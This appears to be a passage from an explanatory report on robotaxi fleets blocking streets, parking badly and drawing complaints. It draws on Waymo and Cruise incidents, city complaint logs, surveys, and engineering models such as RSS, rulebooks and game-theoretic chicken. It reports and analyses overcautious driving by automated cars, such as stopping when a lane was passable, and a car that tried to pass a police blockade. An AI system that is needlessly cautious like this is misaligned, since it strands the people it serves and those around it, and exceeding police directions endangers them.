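The Highway Patrol's moving roadblock is similar. One or more patrol cars weave slowly across every lane with their lights on, and nobody may pass. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California and was confused the first time, but slowed down and stayed behind, reasonably guessing that an officer swerving across the road did not want to be passed. Passing would have been dangerous and almost certainly illegal, but the Waymo also failed to recognise the purpose of the manoeuvre, which most human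 drivers can see without having read about it.

On Brannan Street and Oak Street, by contrast, the cars may have broken no law, but they failed to do what the people behind them expected. The December incidents at dark signals mostly belong in this group too, because the cars had the right legal rule but got stuck applying it among drivers who were working out for themselves who would go next.

Regulators have responded much faster to self-driving cars that drove too boldly than to ones that blocked streets. The DMV banned Waymo from the freeways six days after three cars entered a work zone. When dozens of cars helped bring part of San Francisco to a halt, the mayor wrote a letter asking for new rules. The difference follows from the legal test, which lets the DMV act at once when severe injury is likely. A blocked street meets that test only if it keeps help from reaching someone in danger.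 Putting injury first is right, but it gives companies a reason to prefer cars that stop too often over cars that go too readily.

### Why the cars stopped

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes the company's troubles to new situations that its cars "have no script to handle". That explanation fits the moving roadblock and perhaps the hand-directed junctions. It doesn't fit the power cut, because Waymo's cars had a procedure for dark signals. It also fits Brannan Street poorly if the double line was the cause, since the cars then had a clear rule and followed it.

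Excess caution better explains the Oak Street incident, where the car had a passable lane and did not use it. From outside, caution is hard to tell from a missing rule, because the car usually stops in either case. An engineer with the car's data could check whether the software generated the clear lane as an option and scored it as too risky, or never generated it. Engineers would fix the first problem by changing a weight or threshold, and the second by teaching the car a new manoeuvre.

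The power cut caused gridlock rather than just a nuisance because cars had to wait for remote assistance, and something similar happened to Cruise in 2023. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose 300 cars ask for help in the same minute and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. Waymo's 70 or so agents on duty can answer 140 requests a minute, so the last car waits a little over two minutes, even if no cars in other cities need help. By then the first cars have reached the next dark junction and are asking for help again. Any system staffed for ordinary days will have this problem when a whole city's cars need help at once.

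The company could hire more agents or let the cars decide more for themselves. Extra agents would sit idle on most days. A car that requests help less often will sometimes go when a human would have told it to wait, which could cause a crash at a dark junction.

### Many cars, one driver

Self-driving cars that run the same software can all get stuck behind the same obstacle, which almost never happens with human drivers. Suppose one human driver in ten would refuse to cross a double line to pass a parked truck. If 23 drivers arrive and decide independently, an average of 2.3 will wait, and the chance that all of them wait is one in 10<sup>23</sup>. Now suppose 23 cars run the same software, and it keeps the cars from crossing in one out of ten such situations. The average number of waiting cars is still 2.3, but all 23 will wait one time in ten.

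Real drivers are less independent than this, because people copy each other and a long queue discourages anyone from pulling out. The cars are not perfectly alike either. The first has a truck in front of it and the fifteenth has another Waymo, so they may stop for different reasons. Still, the comparison shows why a habit that would hardly matter in one driver can block a street when a company copies it into thousands of cars.

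Shared software can also bring the cars to the same place. The presence of twenty-three vehicles from one company on one street suggests that they had similar instructions about where to go, perhaps because of a nearby depot or because the software calculated the same quickest route for all of them. The cars in the Presidio had gone where their passengers were, as taxi drivers do, but independent taxi drivers would have given up on the area at different times, and some would have avoided it.

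The same uniformity should make the problem easier to fix. If a remote agent finds a safe way round a truck for the first car, the company could in principle send that answer to the other 22, and a software update can change how every car in the fleet behaves. Nobody can do this with human drivers. With emergency geofencing, one message from an official can likewise clear all of a company's cars from an area, but this could go wrong if every car leaves by the same street.

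Almost all of these cases come from San Francisco, and all the cases since 2023 involve Waymo. This reflects where the cars operate and how closely they are watched, because California has reporting rules and many people in the city have opinions about robotaxis and phones to record them. It is not evidence that other fleets behave better. By 2024, residents of Wuhan, China, were complaining about traffic stuck behind driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu, but California filings don't cover incidents there.

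### Why there is hardly ever a rate

The DMV's new reports should make one rate possible. Companies in commercial service must file their driverless miles each quarter, on the same dates as their immobilisations:

immobilisations per million miles = immobilisations ÷ (miles ÷ 1,000,000)

A hypothetical company that reported 30 immobilisations over 15 million miles would have a rate of 2 per million miles. Real rates calculated this way would omit every stopped car that eventually drove off by itself.

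Failure rates can't be calculated for most of the cases above, because either the number of failures or the total to compare it with is missing. Waymo gave the number of dark signals that its cars passed in December, but not the number where they got stuck. The June recall report described more than a dozen incursions into work zones, but press accounts of it didn't include the number of freeway miles driven. Herger counted 23 cars on Brannan Street, but nobody knows how many Waymos met a double-parked truck that week and went around it without trouble.

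"Dozens" of stranded cars on the Fourth of July means at least 24, or roughly one for every 17,000 rides at Waymo's February pace of 400,000 rides a week. This figure is nearly useless because it divides one evening's failures in one part of San Francisco by a week of rides in every city the company serves. The rate around the Presidio that night would have been much higher. Averages generally hide this kind of failure, because thirty cars that stall separately on quiet streets produce the same rate per mile as thirty that stall together and close a district.

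There is also no equivalent figure for human drivers. Waymo can publish comparisons of its crash rate with theirs because police record their crashes, but nobody counts how often people stop in a live lane to unload, wait for a friend or look at a map. If Herger is right about Brannan Street, a double-parked van started the queue, and no company had to report the van.

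## What complaints and public surveys show

A self-driving car that holds up traffic and then drives away may never appear in a company's filings, but the people stuck behind it can still call the city, write to a council member or post a video. Complaints also cover problems that crash reports don't include, such as headlights shining into a bedroom at two in the morning.

### Robotaxis outside the house

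In May 2026, Waymos began parking outside Chuck Hudson's house in Westchester, a Los Angeles neighbourhood near the airport. He estimated that they came six to twelve times a day, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026). Some came at 1 or 2 a.m., when their headlights shone through his windows and he could hear their reversing alarms from bed. His security camera recorded several Waymos competing for the same space.

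Another resident, Ruchi Jain, minded the lost parking more. Travellers already leave their cars in the area to avoid paying at the airport, and the Waymos took some of the remaining spaces. A third resident, Stephanie Herrera, told the station that the cars "usually" didn't stay long.

Waymo replied that its cars park between trips to reduce congestion, save energy and reach riders sooner. That is reasonable, since an empty taxi has to go somewhere, but the headlights bother a few households while the benefits are spread among riders across the district. In Atlanta, dozens of empty Waymos circled one residential street more than once, according to CarPro. Waymo told NBC News that it had worked with its partner to address the routing.

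Hudson complained to Waymo and to his council member, Traci Park, who said the practice broke city rules. Waymo stopped sending cars to his block and, according to Park, agreed to end the practice throughout Westchester.

This could happen even when every car drove well, because their shared software kept sending them to the same kerb. Waymo could fix the problem by changing where they went.

In the summer of 2023, an Austin family made a similar complaint, reporting more than 20 Cruise cars in 20 minutes on their quiet street. Another resident said that loud Cruise cars disturbed his home several times a night as they drove past. A year later, someone in Austin complained that a Waymo's red rear lights shone through the bedroom blinds all night. In the complaint, quoted in Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024), the person asked officials how they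 would like a robot with red lights and cameras outside their own homes.

### Awkward places to stop

Stopping for passengers causes trouble too. One Austin resident alleged that a Waymo blocked the way in and out of a church car park for more than five minutes during Sunday services. Another Waymo reportedly waited for its passenger in a disabled parking space outside an elementary school. Both cases are in Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026), which draws on city records that The Wall Street Journal obtained.

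Those records list 83 parking tickets in Austin since 2024, worth $9,325. Officers wrote 64 for stopping in tow-away zones, 13 for unpaid meters and nine for double parking. These total 86, so a few tickets may have covered two violations. The double-parking tickets are the closest to discourtesy, since an unpaid meter doesn't delay anyone. Waymo told the newspaper that it did not expect to be treated differently from other owners.

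San Francisco's numbers are much larger. Waymo received 589 parking tickets there in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Its Bay Area fleet also grew, from more than 800 cars in mid-2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. That is about five tickets per car in 2025 and about six in 2026 at an annual rate, so most of the recent increase comes from having more cars. Waymo said it was cooperating with the city and learning from the cars' mistakes. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 one of the company's cars was still driving around the city with a ticket stuck to its windscreen.

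A few places account for many of the tickets. Electrek (2026) found 577 at one address near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at another on Beach Street and 288 along a stretch of Drumm Street. These are busy areas with little legal kerb space, where human drivers also stop illegally to let people out. Moving these three pick-up points should be one of the easier fixes in this field.

### Fifty minutes at a green light

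On 20 May 2026, a woman named Emily posted a video of herself stuck behind two Waymos at a traffic light, with the caption "Who can I yell at because what?" Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* reports that she sat through ten green lights before she called 911 and waited 50 minutes in total. Ten cycles of a typical signal take between ten and twenty minutes, so much of the wait probably came after the call.

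When an empty self-driving car blocks traffic, there is no driver to honk at or question, so someone has to reach the company, which is slow even for officials. San Francisco's transport agency created a dispatch category called "Driverless Car Incidents" after complaints about unplanned stops increased in 2024. Its calls to Waymo to resolve these incidents have averaged about 20 minutes, according to Futurism.

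Emily's video has more than 4.3 million views, presumably because a 50-minute wait behind two empty cars is bizarre. The view count doesn't measure how often such waits happen. CNN found hundreds of incidents in government records, lawsuits, city complaints and social media videos, according to SFist (2026), but that collection doesn't measure how often they happen either.

### Austin's complaint log

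Austin keeps one of the more useful public records of autonomous vehicle incidents. City staff update it weekly with reports from other departments and from calls to 311, the city's non-emergency line. According to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page, staff do not validate the reports, and the log leaves out incidents that people post only on social media.

Austin received its first 19 robotaxi complaints between July and early September 2023, mostly about Cruise, according to Axios' *Complaints mount as robotaxis roll through Austin streets* (2023). They divide by main grievance as follows.

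| Main grievance | Complaints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a lane, a street or the way out of a venue | 5 | A car stopped in the middle lane for no apparent reason |
| Noise or heavy robotaxi traffic on a home street | 4 | Three or four cars at a time came past until about 2 a.m. |
| Ignoring police directions or road closures | 3 | An officer had to stand within two feet of a car to hold it back |
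| Crowding or passing a fire engine | 3 | A car passed an engine at a stop sign, found no room to cut in and blocked oncoming traffic |
| Nearly hitting a pedestrian or an ambulance | 2 | A car nearly struck a man crossing downtown at night |
| Collision | 2 | A car left the road and hit a small electrical building |

Several complaints would fit in two rows. For example, the car that the officer held back later blocked a lane for about five minutes. Only two of the 19 complaints involved a collision, and the two largest groups are mostly about nuisances. Cruise's spokesperson told Axios that the company took the concerns seriously and wanted to be a good neighbour.

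Police officers and firefighters made 11 of these 19 complaints, and 31 of the 73 that the city had logged by December 2024. They are a tiny part of Austin's population, but they work in the street at night, meet the cars in difficult conditions and write reports as part of their job. As a result, the log covers emergency scenes more than ordinary merges. The most serious case came on 1 March 2026, when a Waymo stopped across a street and blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. According to The Austin Chronicle, city officials said this did not affect patient care. Blocked traffic and ignored police directions together made up 25% of reports from July 2023 to June 2026, according to a Statesman article quoted in *More robotaxi safety issues* on the blog Off the Kuff.

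The number of complaints in Austin's log has followed the size of the fleets. It reached 40 by early October 2023, more than double the total a month earlier, according to Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023). Cruise then paused its service, and the city added only 33 complaints in the next 14 months. The log had 248 by the time The Austin Chronicle reported on it in spring 2026. Waymo had more than 100 cars in the city by August 2025, and four other companies had about 90 between them, according to city official Bray's slides in *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (2025).

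Complaints per mile may since have fallen. Dallas Observer (2026) counted 31 Austin reports for 2026 by about May, or seven or eight a month. Subtracting those from the Chronicle's total leaves roughly 144 from December 2024 to the end of 2025, or about 11 a month. Meanwhile, Waymo was driving far more. Its driverless total across all its cities rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million six months later. The cars may have improved, or people in Austin may have got used to them and become less likely to call 311 about a hesitant robotaxi than they were in 2023.

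Excluding the 53 complaints about Cruise that Axios counted leaves 195. Waymo drove 21 million driverless miles in Austin through June 2026, which gives a rough rate of nine complaints per million miles, though some of the 195 concern other companies. Waymo told Axios in 2024 that rides with problems were a small fraction of its total, and the rate supports this for reported problems. There is no comparable rate for human drivers, since few people call the city about a stranger who hesitated at a junction.

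Reporting habits both raise and lower the number of complaints. A robotaxi has sensors on its roof and a known owner, so twelve visits by twelve Waymos seem like the work of one persistent offender, in a way that visits by twelve human drivers would not. On its *Report autonomous vehicle incidents* page, the City of San Francisco asks callers for the time, place and company, and few people will provide all that to report a slow merge. The Frisc notes that many close calls in San Francisco go unrecorded, and that robotaxi companies have been reluctant to give the city data.

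Complaints also favour people who know whom to call. Hudson had a camera, a council member's attention and sixteen years in the neighbourhood, and the cars left his block but were still on nearby streets. If a company moves its cars whenever residents object, it may send them to a place where people complain less, and a map of complaints would then show no problem there.

### Too timid or too pushy

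In 2023, people complained that self-driving cars were both too timid and too pushy. Some Austin residents reported Cruise cars that stopped dead in the road, while firefighters reported cars that drove right up to their engines. One police officer wrote that when he directed traffic against the lights, the cars would either drive straight through or just stop. The city's "Ignored police directions" category covers both responses, so the city's categories don't show whether the cars are too timid or too pushy.

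Since 2025, some people have come to think that Waymos are bolder. A resident of East Austin wrote on Reddit that the cars had become "15% more aggressive", apparently a general impression. Another said that they ran stop signs all the time. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* collected these comments, which fit the company's stated effort to make its cars more assertive. ABC15, a Phoenix television station, describes videos of Waymos cutting off a bus that had the right of way and blocking a major intersection. Maxwell says that the Waymo in the November 2026 encounter on Interstate 280 tailgated and tried to get past the patrol cars.

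Crash reports, by contrast, suggest that Waymos are too cautious. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that were serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag. When the Waymo had made a mistake, it was almost always of this kind, as when a car stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. The article covers only serious crashes, so it would not include a Waymo that pushed into a queue and made someone brake.

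Public comment seems to have shifted since 2025 towards describing the cars as pushy. It is less clear that their behaviour has changed as much. People had called these cars timid for years, so bold driving was more newsworthy. The two Waymos at the green light show that some cars were still too timid in May 2026.

### Drivers who go first because the car will stop

Riley Rojas, who lives in Austin, says she loves to see a Waymo at a junction because she can go ahead of it, even when it has the right of way. "I don't care that you were at the stop sign first, Waymo, I'm going," she says in a TikTok video that InsideEVs describes. She has noticed that Waymos wait longer at stop signs, and she trusts their safety systems to stop for her.

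The InsideEVs headline suggests that she is not alone, but the article quotes no other driver who does this. The other people it cites are passengers who found the cars cautious and Reddit users who found them aggressive. So the direct evidence is one person's account of her own habit, although the idea is obvious enough that others have surely had it. Engineers' theory of how such exploitation works does not depend on how many people have posted about it.

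This behaviour would be almost completely absent from complaint data. Rojas has no reason to complain, since she gets through the junction sooner, and the Waymo's passenger may not realise that it was the car's turn. Drivers behind the Waymo might complain, but probably about the Waymo rather than Rojas.

If the Reddit users are right that self-driving cars have become bolder, her habit of pulling out in front of them also relies on behaviour that a software update may already have changed. A car would almost certainly still try to avoid a crash, but it might brake later than she expects.

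### What people say they want

Surveys can reach people who never complain, though many ask about robotaxis in general. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. These findings are useful to a legislator, but they don't show how Texans think a robotaxi should merge, or whether they have a view on it.

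In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) asked people directly about manners, although the vehicle was a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or airport. They recruited 131 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of the 116 who passed an attention check. Each person imagined being either a pedestrian or a passenger on the cart, then judged the cart's possible actions in sketches of nine situations.

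In one sketch, the cart was stuck behind a pedestrian who had other walkers on one side and traffic pylons on the other. Most people in the pedestrian's role said they would move over, usually to the right. Passengers preferred the cart to stay behind until there was space. In eleven comments, they said the cart should not rely on people getting out of its way.

Some pedestrians said they stepped aside to let a faster vehicle pass, but others did so because they felt anxious with a cart behind them or feared it would hit them. A nervous person stepping aside looks just like a polite one on the cart's cameras, so a developer who counted how often people made way could easily mistake unease for acceptance.

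When the cart came up behind a group, people thought it was safer for it to follow at the group's pace than to ask for a way through. Passengers also found the request inappropriate and trusted the cart less after it. When a pedestrian was crossing the cart's path, people felt safer if it slowed or stopped than if it swerved without slowing down. If the cart was going to go first, they rated it safer when it signalled with lights and sound. With a child nearby, they considered a complete stop safer and more intelligent than steering around the child.

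These answers favour a patient vehicle, but the setting encourages such answers. The cart had a top speed of 9.5 mph, and the sketches showed no impatient drivers queuing behind it, so respondents could approve of a full stop without having to wait behind it. Golchoubian and colleagues acknowledge that sketches from above leave out speed, timing and much of the surroundings, and that the pandemic kept them from testing a real cart.

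## Rules written by engineers and the theory of who goes first

If people answering a survey ask for a patient vehicle, the engineer who writes its rules has to define patience in metres and seconds. Engineers often write driving behaviour as a finite-state machine, which lists the car's possible actions (keeping its lane, yielding, turning) and the conditions for switching between them. The taxi at the narrowed street, for example, needed a gap of at least three seconds to merge.

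Each condition depends on assumptions about other people. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, consider a car approaching a marked pedestrian crossing. The car should stop for someone who wants to cross there, but it is less clear what to do if the person is a few metres from the markings. An adult would probably wait for the car to pass, while a child might think they had right of way. Passengers may want the car to stop only if it would otherwise hit someone, and pedestrians may want it to slow down early. Salem and colleagues want developers to record such assumptions next to the rules, so that somebody can find the faulty one later. When the car stopped beside the family at the kerb, the faulty assumption might have been that anyone so close to the road wants to cross.

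### A formula for a safe gap

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present one of the best-known sets of written rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and wanted a mathematical version of the "duty of care", the legal principle that people should take reasonable care not to harm others. RSS forbids a car to run into the one ahead or to cut in recklessly, and it treats right of way as "given, not taken". A car must also take extra care where visibility is poor and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

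The following distance allows for a bad case, in which the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind needs a moment to respond, and may even be speeding up during that moment. It then brakes more gently than the car in front. The safe distance is how far the rear car travels before it stops, minus how far the front car travels before it stops:

*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*ρ)² ÷ 2*b*<sub>gentle</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub>² ÷ 2*b*<sub>hard</sub>

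If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The values below are for a merge at 54 km/h.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *v*<sub>r</sub> | Speed of the rear car | 15 m/s |
| *v*<sub>f</sub> | Speed of the front car | 15 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Most the rear car might accelerate while responding | 2 m/s² |
| *b*<sub>gentle</sub> | Least the rear car will then brake | 4 m/s² |
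| *b*<sub>hard</sub> | Most the front car might brake | 8 m/s² |

The rear car covers 7.5 m while responding, another 0.25 m because it speeds up, and 32 m while braking from 16 m/s. The front car covers 14.06 m. The safe distance is therefore 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06 = 25.7 m.

A merging taxi needs this distance both ahead and behind, so that it can stop behind the car in front and the car behind can stop behind it. With a taxi 5 m long, the gap has to be 25.7 + 5 + 25.7 = 56.4 m, which takes almost four seconds to pass at that speed. This is optimistic because it assumes the car behind responds in half a second, as a computer would. If its driver needs a full second, the distance behind the taxi rises to 38 m and the whole gap to 69 m.

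### The gaps human drivers accept

Human drivers often merge into much smaller gaps. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines 3,172 cases, recorded by Waymo's cars, in which one human driver cut in front of another. The median distance left to the car behind was 9.57 m. When that car was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median was 9.25 m, about a third of the distance the formula requires.

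This comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers counted only cut-ins that began within 25 m of the car behind, which excluded any driver who left the full RSS distance. The median for the smallest distance during the manoeuvre, 13.21 m, is also larger than the median at the moment of entry, which cannot be right if both cover the same cut-ins. The recordings show that drivers often accept a gap of about 10 m, but they don't show how often drivers leave less than the formula requires.

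*Extraction and Analysis of Highway On-Ramp Merging Scenarios from Naturalistic Trajectory Data* (2021) reports that among drivers recorded joining a German motorway in front of another car, half left that car a gap of less than 3.0 seconds, and a quarter left less than 2.0. At 90 km/h, the RSS settings above require 2.3 seconds, so between a quarter and a half of these drivers would have broken the rule. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which uses a similar formula, found that roughly one in four recorded lane changes left too little room for the car behind, in both German and Chinese traffic.

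Most human merges would therefore satisfy the formula, and a car that followed it would merge without much trouble on a fairly empty road. Drivers who break it presumably do so mostly in dense traffic, where long gaps don't open up.

On the taxi's narrowed street, traffic crawls at 15 km/h with 8 m between cars. At that speed the formula requires only 4.6 m in front of and behind the taxi, but adding the taxi's own length brings the required gap to 14 m. The taxi can't go until someone gives it another 6 m. A human driver would nose in with a metre or two to spare, and the driver behind would drop back over the next few seconds. Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, note that drivers are known to relax their safety margins for a short time after a lane change. The formula has no term for a margin that is too small now but will soon recover.

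Human drivers don't seem to have a fixed threshold either. *Key Variables of Merging Behaviour*, a comparison of motorway recordings from France and the Netherlands, found that drivers were quite likely to reject a gap larger than the one they finally took. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (2020) cites research in which the most important influence was the length of lane remaining. Drivers in that research accepted smaller gaps as the lane ran out, whereas the taxi's threshold was still three seconds at the end of its lane.

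### Choosing the numbers

RSS allows some assertive driving. A car may change lanes even if the driver behind has to slow down, as long as there is room to do so safely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explicitly reject a stricter rule under which a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because such a car would block traffic.

How timidly the car drives depends mainly on the braking rates its engineers assume. If they assume that every car will brake at no less than 6 m/s² instead of 4, the following distance at 54 km/h falls from 25.7 m to 15 m, and the merge needs 35 m instead of 56. If they make no assumption about how hard the car in front might brake, the following distance rises to almost 40 m, because the taxi has to treat that car as if it were already stopped. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that people don't expect the car in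 front to brake like a race car, and that a car driving on that assumption would probably annoy everyone else.

There is no natural choice of braking value. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses one that roughly reproduces a German rule of thumb, by which the safe distance in metres is half the speed in km/h. That gives 27 m at 54 km/h, close to the 25.7 m in the example, so the formula requires about the distance German drivers are told to keep on a motorway. A United Nations regulation for driver-assistance systems, which Mattas and colleagues used as a benchmark, requires only 15 m to the car behind when both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h).

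Some systems on sale don't meet even the UN requirements. In autumn 2024, Mattas and colleagues tested cars with assisted lane changes on a motorway near Nashville, where the UN regulation does not apply. None of the three cars with enough data to judge their safety margins met the requirements. All three sometimes made the car behind slow down, and one forced a hard reaction. A human driver was supervising each car and could have refused the manoeuvre, which nobody can do in an empty taxi.

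Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers, because those numbers determine what every driver may assume about every other. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, because it depends on what a society accepts. Raising *b*<sub>gentle</sub> from 4 to 6 also changes how long six people wait behind a taxi, though the engineer who raises it may think of it as a fact about brakes.

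### Ranking the rules

A gap formula doesn't help when two rules conflict, as they do when a delivery truck blocks the lane beside a double line. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used for such cases. In a rulebook, every possible path gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. Engineers then rank the rules. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

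Some rules can come from outside the traffic code. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists local culture and consumer expectations as other sources, so a courtesy norm could have its own place in the ranking. Engineers can also leave two rules unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example.

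A cost function adds up weighted penalties, so enough small ones can outweigh a big one. With badly chosen weights, a long queue behind the taxi could justify a real risk of hitting someone. Under a strict ranking, no amount of delay justifies any increase in the violation of a higher-ranked rule.

For the truck, three rules are enough. A 1 means that the taxi's choice breaks the rule.

| What the taxi does | Hits something | Crosses the double line | Blocks the lane |
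|---|---|---|---|
| Waits behind the truck | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes round while the opposite lane is empty | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes round into an oncoming car | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the engineers rank avoiding collisions first, staying behind the double line second and not blocking traffic last. The taxi then waits for as long as the truck is there, even if the opposite lane is empty, because going round would mean crossing the line. If the engineers swap the last two rules, the taxi goes round when the opposite lane is empty and waits when it isn't, to avoid a collision. If Herger was right about why the 23 Waymos stopped on Brannan Street, they behaved as the first ranking requires.

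In their example of an obstacle in the road, Censi and colleagues rank the rule against blockage above the rule for lane keeping. They don't claim this order is correct for every country, and they hope national regulators will set the main priorities after public debate. A company that ranks the blockage rule above the rule against crossing a double line has told its cars to break the law in some circumstances, so it would want a regulator's support.

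Neither ranking matches what a considerate driver would do, though. Suppose the blocking rule measures the seconds that other people lose. If the line rule ranks higher, the taxi won't drive for two seconds on the wrong side of an empty road, even to spare forty drivers an hour's delay. If the blocking rule ranks higher, the taxi swings out at once to save one driver a second. Most people would wait a little to see whether the truck was about to leave, then check the road and go round. Engineers can imitate this by starting the count after, say, 30 seconds, but somebody has to choose that delay and decide whether it should be shorter when an ambulance is waiting or longer near a school.

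*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) collects 19 driving rules from earlier research. These can be ranked in more than 10<sup>35</sup> ways, which is too many to manage, so the paper sorts the rules into groups and ranks the groups. One group covers "social interpretability", meaning behaviour that makes a car easy for others to predict. The paper suggests ranking this group higher in dense traffic, where hesitation confuses people.

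The researchers tested their default ranking on an existing set of 92 traffic situations in which people had compared pairs of possible paths. The ranking matched the majority's preference about 81% of the time. This is close to the best one could expect, since a typical person agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time. When the researchers adjusted the ranking to each situation, agreement rose to 86%. In one situation, several pedestrians came close to the car. Under the default ranking, the car would swerve to keep its distance, but most people wanted it to hold its course because the pedestrians had chosen to come near.

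We can learn little about blocking from those results, because the researchers left out the rule about making progress, which the situations were not suitable for testing. None of the 19 rules measures the delay a car causes to others. The closest is the progress rule, which is about the car reaching its own destination.

### The game of chicken

Under RSS, right of way means that other drivers should yield, but they may not. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car facing a green light while another is stuck in the junction. The first car has priority, but it must still brake if it has room to, as any decent driver would. But people who know a car will always brake for them can take its turn whenever they like.

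Game theorists study this kind of conflict with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for the same spot and each hopes the other will give way. Suppose a self-driving taxi and a human driver reach a junction together. The made-up numbers below are seconds lost, and a crash counts as 1,000 seconds.

| | Taxi yields | Taxi goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Human yields** | Each loses 2 | Human loses 3, taxi loses 0 |
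| **Human goes** | Human loses 0, taxi loses 3 | Each loses 1,000 |

If the human is sure the taxi will yield, the human loses 2 seconds by yielding and nothing by going, so the human goes. If the human is sure the taxi will go, the human loses 3 seconds by yielding and 1,000 by going, so the human yields. A taxi that always gives way will lose its turn to everyone who has worked this out. Alhuraish and colleagues credit this game-theoretic argument to Millard-Ball, who predicted that people would widely exploit such cars. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) also asked whether drivers and pedestrians might come to dominate the road at the expense of cars built to avoid accidents.

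The argument works only if people can recognise the car and believe both that it will yield and that it can stop in time. They must also care only about saving time, not about manners, the police or the cameras on the car's roof. And their behaviour in one encounter must not affect how anyone treats them later.

Robotaxis are easy to recognise, and people like Riley Rojas, who goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs, clearly believe that they will yield. There is also some evidence from traffic, where Alhuraish and colleagues found that drivers cutting in front of a Waymo left a median gap of 7.58 m, about 2 m less than in front of a human driver. They acknowledge that these drivers may not be deliberately exploiting the Waymo and may simply trust it to brake smoothly. Cut-ins with gaps of less than 5 m were actually rarer in front of the Waymos.

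The weakest premise is that people care only about their own time. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, cite evidence that people do not rationally maximise their own benefit, even in simple economic games. They also object that game theory leaves out the communication that drivers rely on. In their model, each driver has a plan and changes it only when the risk feels too high, so the driver who tolerates less risk changes plan first and the other keeps going. On this account, drivers could take a robotaxi's turn without meaning to exploit it, because its early braking keeps the risk low for them. Politeness would stop only some of them, since others would not notice that they were pushing in.

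Repeated encounters could make drivers more or less willing to take turns with self-driving cars. Two neighbours who meet every morning at the same narrow bridge have a reason to take turns, while strangers in a city don't. A robotaxi fleet differs from other strangers because its thousands of cars share the same software and so the same reputation. If the cars held their ground when it was their turn, people would soon learn to expect it. But one popular video of a Waymo giving way can lead drivers across a city to push in.

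The remaining reply is that the car should sometimes go. In the table, the human does better by yielding if the chance that the taxi will go is above about one in 500. At that probability, the human loses an average of 2 seconds whether they go or yield.

Soni and Fox (2026) tested Sequential Chicken, a model built on this idea, in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. The model divides the approach to a crossing point into many small steps. At each step, the car and the pedestrian both choose to go fast or slow. Both become more likely to slow down as they get closer, but there is always some chance that the car won't yield, so the pedestrian can't be certain of going first.

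Soni and Fox suggest that the threat of passing uncomfortably close might be enough, without the threat of a crash. If a fright counted in the table as a loss of 20 seconds for the human, instead of the 1,000 for a crash, the taxi would have to go far more often, roughly one time in ten, but nobody would get hurt.

In the experiment, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving vehicle. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of the recorded conflicts. People became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts. But the best fit implied that they treated a collision as no worse than a 3-second delay, which is unrealistically low for a real collision. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, the pedestrians had to take small, slow steps, and a passenger was ready to stop the vehicle. The passenger had to stop it three times, and the pedestrians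 involved said they had been testing the passenger on purpose. The experiment also didn't include a vehicle that always yielded, so it can't show that occasional assertiveness prevents exploitation.

Sequential Chicken also conflicts with RSS. A car that must avoid every crash it can will give way at the last moment, so it cannot credibly threaten to keep going. It can still be assertive earlier, while it has room to stop, by keeping its speed or creeping forward as human drivers do at a four-way stop. This would not deter someone with strong nerves who knows the rule perfectly, but it should work on people who are unsure whose turn it is. Early assertiveness is probably the only acceptable kind, because no company could defend a random chance of a collision.

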